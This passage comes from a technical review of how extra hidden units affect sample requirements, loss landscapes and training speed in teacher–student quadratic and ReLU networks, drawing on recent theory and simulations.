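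They estimated where the information disappears in a finite network by computing the squared overlap above the predicted threshold, fitting a straight line to it and extending the line to zero. This estimate falls steadily as the student gets wider, even where the predicted threshold rises. They conclude that overparametrisation helps in practice. This is plausible, but the extrapolation assumes that the overlap vanishes like a square root, and the simulations supporting the finite-size argument cover only m = m* = 1.

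The thresholds above describe curvature before the first training step, not the number of samples that gradient descent requires. For a minimal student with a = 1, the threshold at the start is 1.13 and the one that governs training is about 6.55. Annesi and colleagues show that increasing the width lowers the first threshold, but they describe its effect on the second as an open problem.

### How many units remove the spurious minima

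Another line of work proves that spurious minima are absent everywhere, so it doesn't matter which part of the loss surface training passes through. McRae (2025), in *Phase retrieval and matrix sensing via benign and overparametrized nonconvex optimization*, proved that for a one-unit teacher and Gaussian inputs, the squared loss has no spurious minima if n is at least a constant times d and

$$m\ge C\left(1+\frac{d\log d}{n}\right),$$

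where C is an unspecified constant. With n proportional to d, a width of order log d is enough. The result also covers inputs with independent, light-tailed entries, under mild conditions.

The argument extends the one for m ≥ d, in which an idle unit lets the student lower the loss along any direction u where uᵀGu is negative (G is the gradient of the loss with respect to A). A narrower student may have no idle unit, but it can add a small multiple of u to a random combination of its units. That combination already contributes to the output, so changing it has side effects. If no change of this kind lowers the loss, then

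$$u^\top G\,u+\frac{2}{m}\cdot\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}f(x_k)\,(x_k\cdot u)^2\ge 0\qquad\text{for every }u .$$

The second term is the average side effect. It shrinks as m grows because a random combination of m units accounts for only 1/m of the student's output. Without this term, G would have no negative eigenvalues, and convexity would imply that the student has reached the global minimum.

With the term included, the student can stop at a positive loss, but only a limited one. Let Λ be the largest eigenvalue of the average of the matrices y_k x_k x_kᵀ. For a one-unit teacher, the inequality implies that

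$$E_n\le\frac{\Lambda}{m+2}\,\|u\|^2 ,$$

where E_n is the empirical loss (up to the factor of 2 introduced earlier) and u is the difference between w* and any chosen combination of the student's weight vectors. The other half of the proof shows that E_n is at least a constant times the squared distance between A and A*. This uses the fact that the student's output is never negative, so the contributions of surplus units can't cancel one another. Once m is large enough compared with Λ, both bounds can hold only if the student matches the teacher.

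The width that the proof requires depends on Λ, half the top eigenvalue of the matrix A_n from the correlation loss. When n is proportional to d, extreme labels eventually make that eigenvalue grow like log d, which is why the width requirement contains a logarithm.

The logarithmic factor can go in either the number of samples or the number of hidden units. With n of order d log d, the same paper recovers an earlier result that even a minimal student has no spurious minima. With n of order d, the proof requires a width of order log d. A minimal student may still have no spurious minima at that sample size, but the existing proofs don't cover that case. They rely on the loss being convex near the teacher, and other researchers have shown that this fails when n is much smaller than d log d.

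Gradient flow from a random start almost surely ends at a local minimum, so a student of this modest width learns a one-unit teacher from a constant number of samples per dimension. At d = 2,048, log d is about 8, and a student with 8 units has about 16,000 weights, compared with 4.2 million for a student with m = d. The theorem doesn't specify C, so 8 units may not be enough, and it doesn't specify the constant in the number of samples either.

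McRae's simulations suggest that even fewer units can be enough. Each problem had a random teacher with d = 50 and a small number of Gaussian samples per dimension. McRae trained students with one, two and three units on the same data. The three-unit student recovered the teacher in all 100 problems, while narrower students failed on some of them. This is close to the controlled comparison that the 2020 papers lack, since the students differed only in width. The remaining limitations are the small dimension and the training method. McRae trained with a trust-region method, which uses curvature as well as slope, so the success rates may not apply to plain gradient descent.

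The squared loss is again part of the difficulty. A follow-up, McRae's *Phase retrieval via overparametrized nonconvex optimization* (2025), studies the amplitude loss, which compares the square roots of the student's output and the label:

$$\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl(\sqrt{f(x_k)}-\sqrt{y_k}\,\bigr)^2 .$$

In the corresponding bound, the matrices x_k x_kᵀ are no longer multiplied by the labels, so extreme labels lose their influence. For large d, the largest eigenvalue of their average is close to (1 + 1/√α)², where α = n/d. This is about 1.9 at 7 samples per dimension and doesn't grow with d. A constant width is therefore enough when n is proportional to d, though the proof needs at least two units. McRae notes that others have proved a similar result for minimal students with smoothed versions of this loss, and that it is unclear whether the unsmoothed loss requires an extra unit. Changing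 the loss can thus remove the need for most of the extra width, and perhaps all of it.

The width known to suffice is much larger for structured measurements. In a coded diffraction pattern, a random mask modifies the signal and a detector records the intensities of its Fourier transform, which gives d measurements per mask. *Stable Recovery and Benign Overparameterized Landscapes for Phase Retrieval* proves that there are no spurious minima with about log d masks, or about d log d measurements, if the width is of order log⁵ d. Four of the five logarithms arise because the loss controls the squared distance between A and A* only up to a factor of log⁴ d, and the fifth comes from the largest eigenvalue, as before. Ignoring constants, log⁵(2d) is smaller than d only when d exceeds about half a million. For smaller signals the theorem does not improve on m = d, although the width actually needed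 may be much lower.

Extra width can hurt in some problems of this type. McRae cites a counterexample by Richard Zhang for the more general task of recovering a low-rank matrix from linear measurements, where a student that is too wide can have spurious minima very far from the truth even though a narrower one has none. In phase retrieval the measurements are squares, so they can't be negative, and this extra structure lets McRae's theorem hold for every width above the minimum.

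### What extra units cost in training time

Each gradient step takes about m times as much computation for a student with m units as for one with a single unit. Surplus units add more to training time by slowing the fall in loss once the student is close to the teacher.

Martin and colleagues derived the rates for gradient flow on the population loss. Let μ be the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the teacher's matrix:

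- If m = m* < d, the loss falls at least as fast as e^(−4μt).
- If m* is smaller than both m and d, the guarantee is only that the loss falls like 1/t².
- If m and m* are both at least d, the loss falls at least as fast as e^(−8μt).

Their simulations agree with the rates for m = m* and for surplus units. The slow case is the relevant one for a small teacher because it occurs with just one extra hidden unit.

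The cause is easiest to see with a one-unit teacher of length 1 and a two-unit student. Suppose the student has nearly matched the teacher, but its matrix A still has a small eigenvalue s in a direction perpendicular to w*. This surplus has to vanish. The force that shrinks the surplus weights is proportional to the weights themselves and to the remaining error, and the error comes from those same weights. Both factors fade together, which gives

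$$\frac{ds}{dt}=-\frac{16}{3}\,s^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad s\approx\frac{3}{16\,t}$$

at late times, and a loss of about 0.023/t². If the surplus units were pushed down at a fixed rate instead, the loss would fall exponentially.

Repeating the calculation for m − 1 surplus directions (with m ≤ d) gives a loss of about

$$\frac{3(m-1)}{32\,(m+2)}\cdot\frac{1}{t^2} .$$

This turns into the following training times, where the row for the minimal student ignores constant factors and the early phase of training:

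| Student units | Time to reach a loss of 10⁻⁵ | Time to reach a loss of 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 48 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 84 | 27,000 |
| very many | 97 | 31,000 |

Most of the slowdown comes from the first extra unit, and going from two units to very many only doubles the training time. The required accuracy matters far more, because each hundredfold reduction in the loss multiplies the training time by ten. The 2020 simulations of wide students stopped at a population loss of 10⁻⁵, so this probably contributed to their long runs, along with the slowdown near the sample threshold.

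Early in training, however, extra units speed up learning. Wang and Abernethy (2020), in *Understanding How Over-Parametrization Leads to Acceleration*, trained students with 1, 3 and 10 units on a one-unit teacher, with input dimension d = 10, n = 200 samples and very small initial weights. In every run, the loss barely moved at first and then fell quickly. The fall began sooner with wider students.

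Their explanation is that the units search almost independently at first, as they do in one-pass training. Their network adds the squares of its units instead of averaging them, so each unit's projection onto the teacher grows at the same exponential rate whatever the width. Together, m units start with a projection about √m times as large as a single unit's, or about 3.2 times for ten units. A typical initial projection in their experiment is about 0.003 and has to grow roughly 300-fold, so using ten units shortens the slow phase by about a fifth. The time saved grows only with the logarithm of m.

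Wang and Abernethy tested whether wider students learn faster only because they take larger steps. They tried ten step sizes from 0.001 to 1. The best was about 0.2 for all three widths, since training failed to converge with larger steps, and the wider students were still faster at that setting. Their analysis is approximate. It assumes that interactions between units are negligible early in training, which they checked in simulations but did not prove.

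Wang and Abernethy also state a lemma that contradicts the 1/t² rate. According to the lemma, once a student of any width is close enough to the teacher, its distance from the nearest solution shrinks by a constant factor at each step. The lemma can't hold for m > 1. Take a two-unit student in which one unit equals the teacher and the other has weights of length ε perpendicular to the teacher. The population loss in Wang and Abernethy's summed network is then ¾ε⁴. This loss has no curvature in the perpendicular direction at ε = 0, so gradient descent reduces ε ever more slowly. The proof works only if the loss curves upwards in every direction around the solution, which is true only for a minimal student. Their finding about the early phase doesn't depend on the lemma.

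The size of the initial weights determines how noticeable the slow late phase is. If they are very small, the surplus weights are still small when the student reaches the teacher, and the loss may already be low enough to stop training. If they are large, more surplus remains to remove. McRae mentions preconditioned gradient descent as a possible remedy. It rescales each step so that the error shrinks as fast along nearly flat directions as along the rest. Others have analysed it for low-rank matrix problems, and McRae expects their results to carry over to phase retrieval but leaves the calculation to future work.

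## Teachers with many hidden units, noisy labels and weight decay

For a one-unit teacher, extra hidden units save samples because they make the search easier. This saving disappears when the teacher's width grows in proportion to the input dimension. In simulations, a minimal student then recovers the teacher from about the fewest samples any method could use. A wider student needs more samples, up to a limit that depends on weight decay, which penalises large weights.

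### Why the sample size now grows like d²

Let κ* = m*/d and κ = m/d be the widths of the teacher and the student relative to the input dimension. In the extensive-width regime, both ratios stay fixed as d grows. At d = 1,000, a teacher with κ* = 0.1 has 100 hidden units and 100,000 weights. Since the teacher has κ*d² weights, the number of samples also has to grow like d², and the natural measure of sample size is γ = n/d² instead of α = n/d.

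No method learns much when the number of samples n is only proportional to the input dimension d. Cui, Krzakala and Zdeborová (2023), in *Bayes-optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width*, found that nothing beats kernel methods at this sample size. Kernel methods fit a linear model to fixed features of the input. Neural networks outperform them once n is of order d².

Researchers can calculate exact thresholds in this regime because each label xᵀA*x is a sum of about d² products and, after subtracting its mean, is close to Gaussian when d is large. They can therefore replace each matrix x_kx_kᵀ − I, where I is the identity matrix, with a symmetric Gaussian matrix, as Abbasi and colleagues did for PhaseLift. The teacher then affects the thresholds only through the eigenvalues of A*, and random-matrix theory describes exactly how noise changes those eigenvalues.

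The recent papers on this regime also subtract the mean from each squared term, so the teacher and the student compute xᵀAx − tr(A), up to an overall scaling, instead of xᵀAx. I call this the centred network.

### The best any method can do

Maillard, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples*, calculated the smallest average error that any method can achieve, even one that knows the teacher's width and the distribution of its weights. Without label noise, this error reaches zero at

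$$\gamma=\kappa^*-\frac{\kappa^{*2}}{2}\quad(\kappa^*\le 1),\qquad \gamma=\frac12\quad(\kappa^*\ge 1).$$

The formula matches the number of free parameters in the teacher's function. At d = 1,000 and κ* = 0.1, it gives 95,000 samples. Maillard and colleagues derived it with the replica method and sketched a proof. According to *The Nuclear Route* (Erba, Troiani and colleagues, 2025), others have since proved it.

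Let a = n/(m*d) be the number of samples per teacher weight, and scale the error so that it is 1 with no data. For a narrow teacher, the error stays at 1 until a = 1/2, then equals 4a(1 − a) until it reaches zero at a = 1. Weak recovery therefore starts at half a sample per weight, as in phase retrieval.

Maillard and colleagues' efficient method, which reaches this limit, combines message passing with a step that corrects the eigenvalues of the current estimate for noise. Its error at d = 100 and d = 200 agreed closely with the theory. The efficient limit and the information limit were the same in every case they examined, whereas message passing for phase retrieval needs 1.13 samples per dimension instead of 1.

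They also trained minimal students by gradient descent from random weights, with κ = κ* = 1/2. The error was very close to twice the smallest achievable error at every sample size. This is expected if training picks a student at random from all those that fit the data, in proportion to how likely each was to be the teacher. The teacher and the student would then be two independent draws from the same distribution. Their squared difference would average twice the variance, and the variance is the smallest achievable error. Averaging the outputs of students trained from many random starts should then remove the student's half of the error, and averaging over 64 starts did so.

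When the teacher has many hidden units, the minimal student's error is twice the Bayes-optimal error, so it reaches zero at the information limit, about one sample per free parameter. With a single hidden unit, the case known as phase retrieval, the minimal student needs about 7 samples per parameter. Extra units therefore cannot reduce the number of samples that gradient descent needs for the wider teacher. The evidence is numerical, and Maillard and colleagues leave the result unproved. Their gradient-descent runs all use a teacher half as wide as the input, so they do not show how narrow a teacher must be before the difficulties of phase retrieval return.

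### Weight decay as a penalty on rank

Weight decay adds λ times the sum of all squared weights to the loss. In a quadratic network, this sum depends only on the matrix A:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m}\|w_j\|^2=m\,\mathrm{tr}(A).$$

Since A has no negative eigenvalues, its trace equals its nuclear norm, the sum of the absolute values of its eigenvalues. For m ≥ d, training with weight decay is therefore equivalent to the convex problem

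$$\min_{A\ \text{without negative eigenvalues}}\ \sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl(f(x_k)-y_k\bigr)^2+\lambda m\,\mathrm{tr}(A).$$

PhaseLift minimises the same trace, but it requires an exact fit.

A trace penalty favours low rank because it sets small eigenvalues to exactly zero. Suppose fitting the data without the penalty would give an eigenvalue a, and with the penalty the student's eigenvalue s ≥ 0 minimises (s − a)² + 2qs. Then s = a − q if a exceeds q, and zero otherwise. With q = 0.2, eigenvalues of 3 and 0.1 become 2.8 and 0. Even if the trained network has thousands of units, it computes a function that a much narrower network could compute.

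Erba and colleagues proved exactly how well such a student performs when d is large, for any m ≥ d and any positive λ. Their theorem gives the training error, the test error and the distribution of the student's singular values. These results amount to a simple description of the trained matrix:

$$\hat A\approx\bigl(A^*+\sqrt{\xi}\,G-qI\bigr)^+,\qquad \xi=\frac{1}{2\gamma}\Bigl(E+\frac{\Delta}{2}\Bigr).$$

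G is a symmetric matrix of Gaussian noise with eigenvalues between −2 and 2, and the superscript + sets negative eigenvalues to zero. E is the student's squared error per dimension, ‖Â − A*‖²/d, and Δ is the variance of the label noise. The student behaves as if it applied the thresholding rule above to a noisy copy of the teacher's matrix. The noise in this copy depends on the student's error because an error in one part of A acts as noise in the labels used to estimate the rest. This effect averages out with more samples. Two equations jointly determine ξ and q.

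With the network scaled this way, the test error depends on the student's width m only through the product λm once m is at least d. A student with m = 10d has the same test error as one with m = d if its weight decay is ten times weaker.

Erba and colleagues ran gradient descent at d = 300 with κ* = 0.2 and no label noise, for 10,000 steps, with 16 random teachers and datasets. The test errors matched the theorem's predicted curves, even where the errors were very small. The theorem describes the global minimum, but for m ≥ d the loss has no other minima, so gradient descent reaches the global minimum if it converges to a minimum. The theorem does not cover how long this takes.

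Letting λ shrink to zero selects the fit with the smallest trace among all those with zero training loss. For narrow teachers, Erba and colleagues found that this student's error also starts to fall at a = 1/2 and then follows

$$\frac{2a}{9}\bigl(4-\sqrt{6a-2}\bigr)^2,$$

which reaches zero at a = 3. At a = 1, where the best method makes no error, the wide student still has 8/9 of its initial error. At a = 2, it has about 0.31. Knowing that the teacher is narrow is thus worth a factor of three in samples, and weight decay recovers only part of that knowledge.

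### Students narrower than the input

A student with fewer than d units cannot represent every matrix without negative eigenvalues, so the convex problem no longer describes its training. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, by Simon Martin, Giulio Biroli and Francis Bach, analyses this case by tracking the student throughout training.

They first derive equations for gradient flow when d is large. Because every step reuses the same samples, the force on the weights at one time depends on the weights at all earlier times. They then assume that this memory fades, which leaves a much simpler equation for the matrix W of all the weights, scaled so that A = WWᵀ:

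$$\frac{dW}{dt}=2r\bigl(A^*+\sqrt{\xi}\,G-A\bigr)W-2\lambda W .$$

The student's matrix moves towards a noisy copy of the teacher's, at a speed set by the constant r. It ends at the same thresholded matrix as before, except that a student with m units keeps only the m largest positive eigenvalues.

The limit on rank has no effect if the thresholded matrix has fewer than m positive eigenvalues, so the overparametrised regime begins at a width κ_min below 1. Above κ_min, the student reaches the same solution as one with m ≥ d, as Erba and colleagues noted for the global minimum. At the recovery threshold with vanishing weight decay, the formula gives κ_min ≈ 0.44 for κ* = 0.2 and 0.70 for κ* = 0.5. At d = 100 and κ* = 0.2, 44 units are thus enough. For the same 2,560 samples, Du and Lee's older guarantee in *On the Power of Over-parametrization in Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation*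 (2018) requires m ≥ √(2n), or 72 units. Their guarantee is proved for general smooth convex losses, while κ_min depends on the assumption about memory.

Stronger weight decay lowers κ_min by removing more eigenvalues. Label noise raises κ_min, especially when there are many samples, because the global minimum uses extra directions to fit the noise.

A student narrower than κ_min ends at a higher training loss than a wide one, probably because its rank is limited rather than because it gets trapped. Martin, Biroli and Bach found evidence that it still reaches the lowest loss possible at its width. They studied Langevin dynamics, which concentrates on the global minima as its noise goes to zero, and found that this limit agreed with their solution for gradient flow. Narrow students do converge more slowly, with the squared distance to the final matrix falling like 1/t instead of 1/t³ when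 d is very large.

Several steps of this analysis remain unproved. The equations for training come from non-rigorous methods in statistical physics, and they replace the real inputs with Gaussian matrices throughout training. Simulations at d = 150 gave very similar curves with and without that replacement. The assumption that memory fades is a conjecture. For students below κ_min, the simplified equation has a few unstable directions when d is large. Martin, Biroli and Bach did prove how the simplified equation behaves. Its predictions agree closely with gradient descent at d = 100, including for narrow students with κ = 0.35 and κ* = 0.3.

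### Extra width raises the recovery threshold

With noiseless labels and no weight decay, Martin, Biroli and Bach conjecture that gradient flow recovers the teacher once

$$\gamma\ge\min\Bigl(\kappa-\frac{\kappa^2}{2},\ \gamma_u\Bigr),\qquad \gamma_u=\kappa^*-\frac{\kappa^{*2}}{2}+\frac{(1-\kappa^*)^2}{2}\int_{s}^{2}x^2\,\frac{\sqrt{4-x^2}}{2\pi}\,dx .$$

The first quantity counts the student's free parameters. The second, γ_u, is the uniqueness threshold, above which the solution that training reaches is isolated. The density in the integral is the semicircle distribution of the eigenvalues of the noise matrix G. The limit s depends on how many surplus units the student has. The part of the semicircle above s has area (κ − κ*)/(1 − κ*), unless this value exceeds one half, in which case s is 0.

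The integral shows why a wider student needs more samples. After the student has matched the teacher's directions, its surplus units fit the largest noise eigenvalues, and the data must supply enough equations to push them to zero. Once there are more surplus units than half the remaining directions, only negative eigenvalues are left for the extra units, and a quadratic network cannot represent those. The threshold therefore stops rising at κ = (1 + κ*)/2.

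Vanishing weight decay changes x² in the integral to x(x − h), where h > 0 is the amount by which the trace penalty lowers each noise eigenvalue, and it also cuts off eigenvalues below h. Evaluating both formulas for a teacher half as wide as the input gives these thresholds for n/d²:

| Student width m/d | No weight decay | Vanishing weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (minimal) | 0.375 | 0.375 |
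| 0.55 | 0.399 | 0.405 |
| 0.60 | 0.420 | 0.418 |
| 0.75 or more | 0.438 | 0.422 |

Extra width raises the threshold in both columns, by at most 17% without weight decay and 13% with it. Weight decay helps wide students but slightly hurts those only a little wider than the teacher. The increase is larger for narrower teachers. At κ* = 0.1, the threshold rises from 0.095 for a minimal student to 0.298 for a wide one without weight decay, and to 0.158 with it.

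For m ≥ d, the threshold with vanishing weight decay follows from Erba and colleagues' theorem by an expansion for small errors, and it agrees with earlier results on recovering matrices. For narrower students, it also relies on the assumption that memory fades. The threshold without weight decay is a conjecture based on many simulations. Neither threshold depends on how the teacher's weights are distributed, provided the teacher's nonzero eigenvalues are bounded away from zero.

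### Testing the counting rule

Sarao Mannelli and colleagues proposed in 2020 that a wide student needs n = d(m* + 1) − m*(m* + 1)/2 samples. When m* = κ*d and d is large, this becomes n ≈ (κ* − κ*²/2)d², which is the information limit. If the rule held, a wide student trained without weight decay would need no more samples than the best possible method.

The newer thresholds contradict this. For centred networks with m ≥ d, Erba and colleagues found that the fit becomes unique only at (1 + 2κ* − κ*²)/4, which agrees with the formula for γ_u:

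| Teacher width m*/d | Counting rule | Vanishing weight decay | Unique fit, centred network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.255 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.158 | 0.298 |
| 0.2 | 0.180 | 0.256 | 0.340 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.422 | 0.438 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The rule falls short of the uniqueness threshold by exactly (1 − κ*)²/4, or (d − m*)²/4 samples. The size of this gap suggests that the rule miscounts the entries of A − A* in the directions perpendicular to the teacher. It leaves out nearly all of these roughly (d − m*)²/2 entries, on the assumption that the ban on negative eigenvalues accounts for them, but in the centred network the ban accounts for only half.

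For very narrow teachers, the rule's prediction goes to zero, while the uniqueness threshold stays at d²/4. Erba and colleagues connect d²/4 to the problem of fitting an ellipsoid to random points, which is possible up to about d²/4 points. They conclude that the rule is wrong when m* is of order d.

Part of the disagreement arises because Sarao Mannelli and colleagues did not centre the network by subtracting the mean. If the student adds cI to the correct matrix, every output of the original network changes by c‖x‖², which is about 100c at d = 100. Centring reduces the change to c(‖x‖² − d), which is typically only about 14c in size and can have either sign, so small adjustments elsewhere in the matrix can cancel it on every sample.

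In the original network, zero training loss nearly fixes the trace. Averaging the fitting equations over the samples gives

$$0=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}x_k^\top(A-A^*)x_k=\mathrm{tr}\bigl((A-A^*)\,\hat\Sigma\bigr),\qquad \hat\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}x_kx_k^\top ,$$

and Σ̂ is close to the identity when n is much larger than d. Every matrix that fits therefore has almost the same trace as A*, and weight decay has almost nothing left to choose between. The fit should then become unique near the threshold for vanishing weight decay. This argument is not a proof, but it agrees with Candès and Li's finding that PhaseLift works without minimising the trace. It also explains how Roddenberry and colleagues could prove uniqueness from a constant times m*d samples, which would be impossible for a narrow teacher if d²/4 were the threshold for the original network too.

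The counting rule still fails after this correction. For narrow teachers, it gives about one sample per teacher weight instead of three. The figure of three matches the 3m* samples per dimension that Abbasi and colleagues calculated for PhaseLift.

The 2020 simulations of wider teachers stopped at d = 16, which is too small to reveal the error. With d = 16 and m* = 8, the rule and 0.422d² both give 108 samples. With m* = 2, the rule gives 45 and the large-d formula about 47. The formula is only approximate at such sizes, and the two predictions differ clearly only in larger networks. At d = 1,000 and m* = 100, the rule gives about 96,000 samples and the formula about 158,000.

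These formulas give the number of samples relative to d², so they cannot reproduce the 2 or 3 samples per dimension for a one-unit teacher, because any fixed multiple of d divided by d² goes to zero in the limit. Martin, Biroli and Bach suspect that teachers with a fixed number of units and teachers whose width grows with d belong to separate regimes. So their result that extra student width never helps does not contradict the advantage of wide students in phase retrieval.

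### Noisy labels and double descent

With noisy labels, fitting the training data exactly is undesirable because it means fitting the noise. The interpolation threshold is the largest sample size at which a student can still fit the data exactly. For m ≥ d and very little noise, it equals the uniqueness threshold of the centred network. It falls towards d²/4 as the noise grows, because labels that are almost pure noise are harder to fit than labels from a narrow teacher.

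In a linear model, the interpolation threshold is usually the point where the number of samples reaches the number of parameters. Here the student has about d²/2 free parameters, but the threshold can be as low as about d²/4 samples, depending on the teacher. This is again because negative eigenvalues are not allowed, which makes many sets of labels impossible to fit.

Near this threshold, more data can make the student worse. As samples are added, the test error first falls, then rises to a peak at the interpolation threshold and falls again. This is double descent, which is usually plotted against the number of parameters instead of samples. Erba and colleagues found a sharp peak for κ* = 0.2 and Δ = 0.5 as weight decay goes to zero. Just below the threshold, very few matrices fit all the noisy labels, and the student must be one of them, however much the noise distorts it. With fewer samples,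 the student can fit the labels using a matrix with a small trace. Above the threshold, it can no longer fit the noise and averages over it instead.

Martin, Biroli and Bach found the same peak using their equations for training, and gradient descent at d = 100 matched it closely. In runs with κ = 0.7, κ* = 0.5 and no weight decay, the training loss was zero below the threshold, and the student's error on the true training labels was exactly what it would be if the student had copied the noise. Above the threshold, the training loss rose while the errors on the true labels and on new inputs both fell.

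Stronger weight decay flattened the peak over the range they tested, and no peak appeared when label noise was weak. They could not determine exactly when double descent occurs. Erba and colleagues found that, for narrow teachers and any fixed, suitably scaled weight decay, the error eventually falls like 3Δm*d/(2n), which is the best possible dependence on n.

Students can also overfit as training continues. In runs with κ = 0.4, κ* = 0.3 and weak weight decay, the test error reached a minimum and then rose. The rise was larger with more label noise. Stopping early would therefore have given a lower test error than training to the end.

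Maillard and colleagues found that with noisy labels, averaging minimal students trained from different random starts no longer achieves the smallest possible error. With enough samples, all the starts lead to the same function, so averaging has no effect.

### Small initial weights

Even without weight decay, gradient descent can favour low-rank solutions when started from small weights. Researchers discovered this in matrix sensing, the task of recovering a matrix from linear measurements. Learning a quadratic network is a special case of this task. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured in 2017 that gradient flow from vanishingly small weights finds the fit with the smallest nuclear norm. Li, Ma and Zhang proved in 2018 that gradient descent from small weights approximately recovers a low-rank matrix even when the student has as many hidden units as inputs. Stöger and Soltanolkotabi showed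 in 2021 that the early steps of gradient descent from small weights act like a spectral method.

Small weights have this effect because, while the student's output is close to zero, the gradient is nearly constant and the weights along each of its eigenvectors grow independently and exponentially, each at its own rate. Suppose two directions start at 10⁻⁶ and grow at rates 2 and 1. When the faster one reaches 1, the slower one has reached only 10⁻³. If both had started at 10⁻², the slower one would have reached 0.1 by then. With smaller initial weights, the weak directions are therefore smaller when the strong ones finish growing, so the student goes through low-rank matrices first and may fit the data before it uses its full width.

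A similar effect occurs in the simpler problem of recovering a vector with few nonzero entries. Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026), in *Compressive Sensing*, describe writing the vector as an entrywise product of several vectors and training these by gradient flow. When the initial values are small, the result is close to the fit with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to have few nonzero entries. The nuclear norm of a matrix is the same sum taken over its eigenvalues.

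In extensive-width simulations, Martin, Biroli and Bach trained students with κ = 0.7 and κ* = 0.5 from Gaussian weights of several variances. Below the interpolation threshold, where more than one solution fits the data, the test error depended strongly on the initial variance. Above it, all the test-error curves coincided with the prediction for vanishing weight decay.

Their conjectured recovery threshold without weight decay does not account for the size of the initial weights. If the results from matrix sensing carry over, a wide student that starts from extremely small weights should recover the teacher at the lower threshold that applies to vanishing weight decay. That would reduce the n/d² needed for recovery from 0.298 to 0.158 at κ* = 0.1, but only from 0.438 to 0.422 at κ* = 0.5. Maillard and colleagues list the effect of small initial weights in this setting as an open question.

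## Evidence from ReLU, sigmoid and other networks

Extra hidden units also make training easier with other activations. Experiments on sparse parity, a hard task, show directly that wider networks need fewer samples. Most of the remaining evidence about sample counts is indirect, because it measures training speed, success with unlimited data or final error on noisy labels.

### What is special about the quadratic activation

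The thresholds for quadratic networks depend on two properties that ReLU networks lack. Rotating the hidden units into one another leaves a quadratic network's output unchanged, and its loss is convex in the d × d matrix A. A ReLU unit outputs its weighted sum when the sum is positive and zero otherwise. If a teacher adds up two squared units with weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), rotating both vectors clockwise by 45 degrees leaves the output at x₁² + x₂². With ReLU units, the same rotation changes the output for the input (1, −1) from 1 to about 1.41.

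A ReLU student can therefore match the teacher's function only by matching its weights. *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (Safran, Yehudai and Shamir, 2020) proves this for Gaussian inputs and teacher units with perpendicular weight vectors of length 1. At zero population loss, every student weight vector is a teacher vector scaled by a non-negative factor, and the factors for each teacher vector add up to 1. A minimal student's solutions are isolated points that differ only in the order of the units. With one extra unit, the solutions form continuous families, because two student units can split a teacher unit between them in any proportion.

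The matrix form also makes it easy to find the best unit to add to a quadratic network. Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir (2014), in *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks*, build such networks one unit at a time. They weight each sample's matrix xxᵀ by the slope of the loss at the current output, sum these matrices and use the leading eigenvector of the result as the new unit's weights. If a unit instead multiplies three different weighted sums, the same step requires solving a problem on a three-dimensional array, which is hard in general.

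A width of d has no special meaning for a ReLU student, so the guarantee for m ≥ d and the figure of 2 to 3 samples per dimension may not apply.

### Traps in ReLU training

In an early test of extra width, Livni and colleagues labelled random inputs of dimension 150 with a ReLU teacher of 60 hidden units, then trained students with 60, 120, 240 and 480 hidden units by stochastic gradient descent. The larger students converged much faster, but the experiment did not vary the number of samples.

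Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, looked for the cause of such difficulties. The population loss of a ReLU student has an exact formula for Gaussian inputs, so they could run gradient descent on it without drawing samples. The teacher's weight vectors were again perpendicular and of length 1. They trained 1,000 students from random weights for each combination of teacher and student width up to 20. When a run stopped at a positive loss, they used exact arithmetic to prove that a spurious minimum lay nearby.

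| Teacher units m* | Stuck with m* units | Stuck with m* + 1 units | Stuck with m* + 2 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% | none found |
| 12 | 58.5% | 0.3% | none found |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | none found |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | none found |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% | not tested |

One extra unit helps a great deal with small teachers and much less with larger ones, so the number of extra units needed probably grows with the teacher, although two were enough at every size tested.

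A minimal ReLU student can get stuck in these traps even with unlimited data, whereas a minimal quadratic student then always recovers the teacher. Collecting more samples would therefore not make the ReLU student reliable, but restarting would. At a failure rate of 90%, it takes 29 independent starts to have a 95% chance that at least one 18-unit student succeeds. A 20-unit student did not fail in any of 1,000 runs. Adding width clearly takes less computation than restarting here, but the experiment uses no samples, so it does not show how many samples either approach needs.

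The smallest trap occurs with six student and six teacher units. Five of the student units each lie close to a different teacher unit, with an entry of 0.99 along it. The sixth points away from the remaining teacher unit, with an entry of −0.60 along it. The other five partly compensate, each with an entry of 0.31 in that teacher unit's direction. Turning the sixth unit around would at first raise the loss, because the other five already produce some of the output it would add.

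### How splitting a unit opens a way down

Safran and colleagues explain why one extra unit can remove such a trap. If a minimal student has stopped at a spurious minimum, splitting one of its units, with weights w_j, into two units with weights w_j/2 each leaves the output unchanged, so the larger student has a stationary point with the same loss. Unlike the original unit, the two halves can move in opposite directions, by u and −u.

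For a single unit, any move changes the student's output, and this adds an upward curvature of ½ in every direction. When the halves move in opposite directions, their effects on the output cancel to first order, and so does this curvature. With L as half the mean squared error, what remains is

$$\Delta L\approx 2\,u^\top K_j\,u,\qquad K_j=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(x)-f_*(x))\,\delta(w_j\cdot x)\,xx^\top\bigr].$$

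The function δ picks out the inputs with w_j·x = 0, where the unit switches on, so K_j averages xxᵀ over these inputs, weighted by the student's error. If K_j has a negative eigenvalue, moving the halves apart along its eigenvector lowers the loss, so the trap has become a saddle.

K_j has the same role as the matrix G in the argument about idle units in quadratic students, but each ReLU unit has its own matrix, and convexity no longer guarantees a negative eigenvalue. Safran and colleagues therefore also assume that the lengths of the student's weight vectors add up to at most m*, and prove that splitting at least one of the units then produces a saddle.

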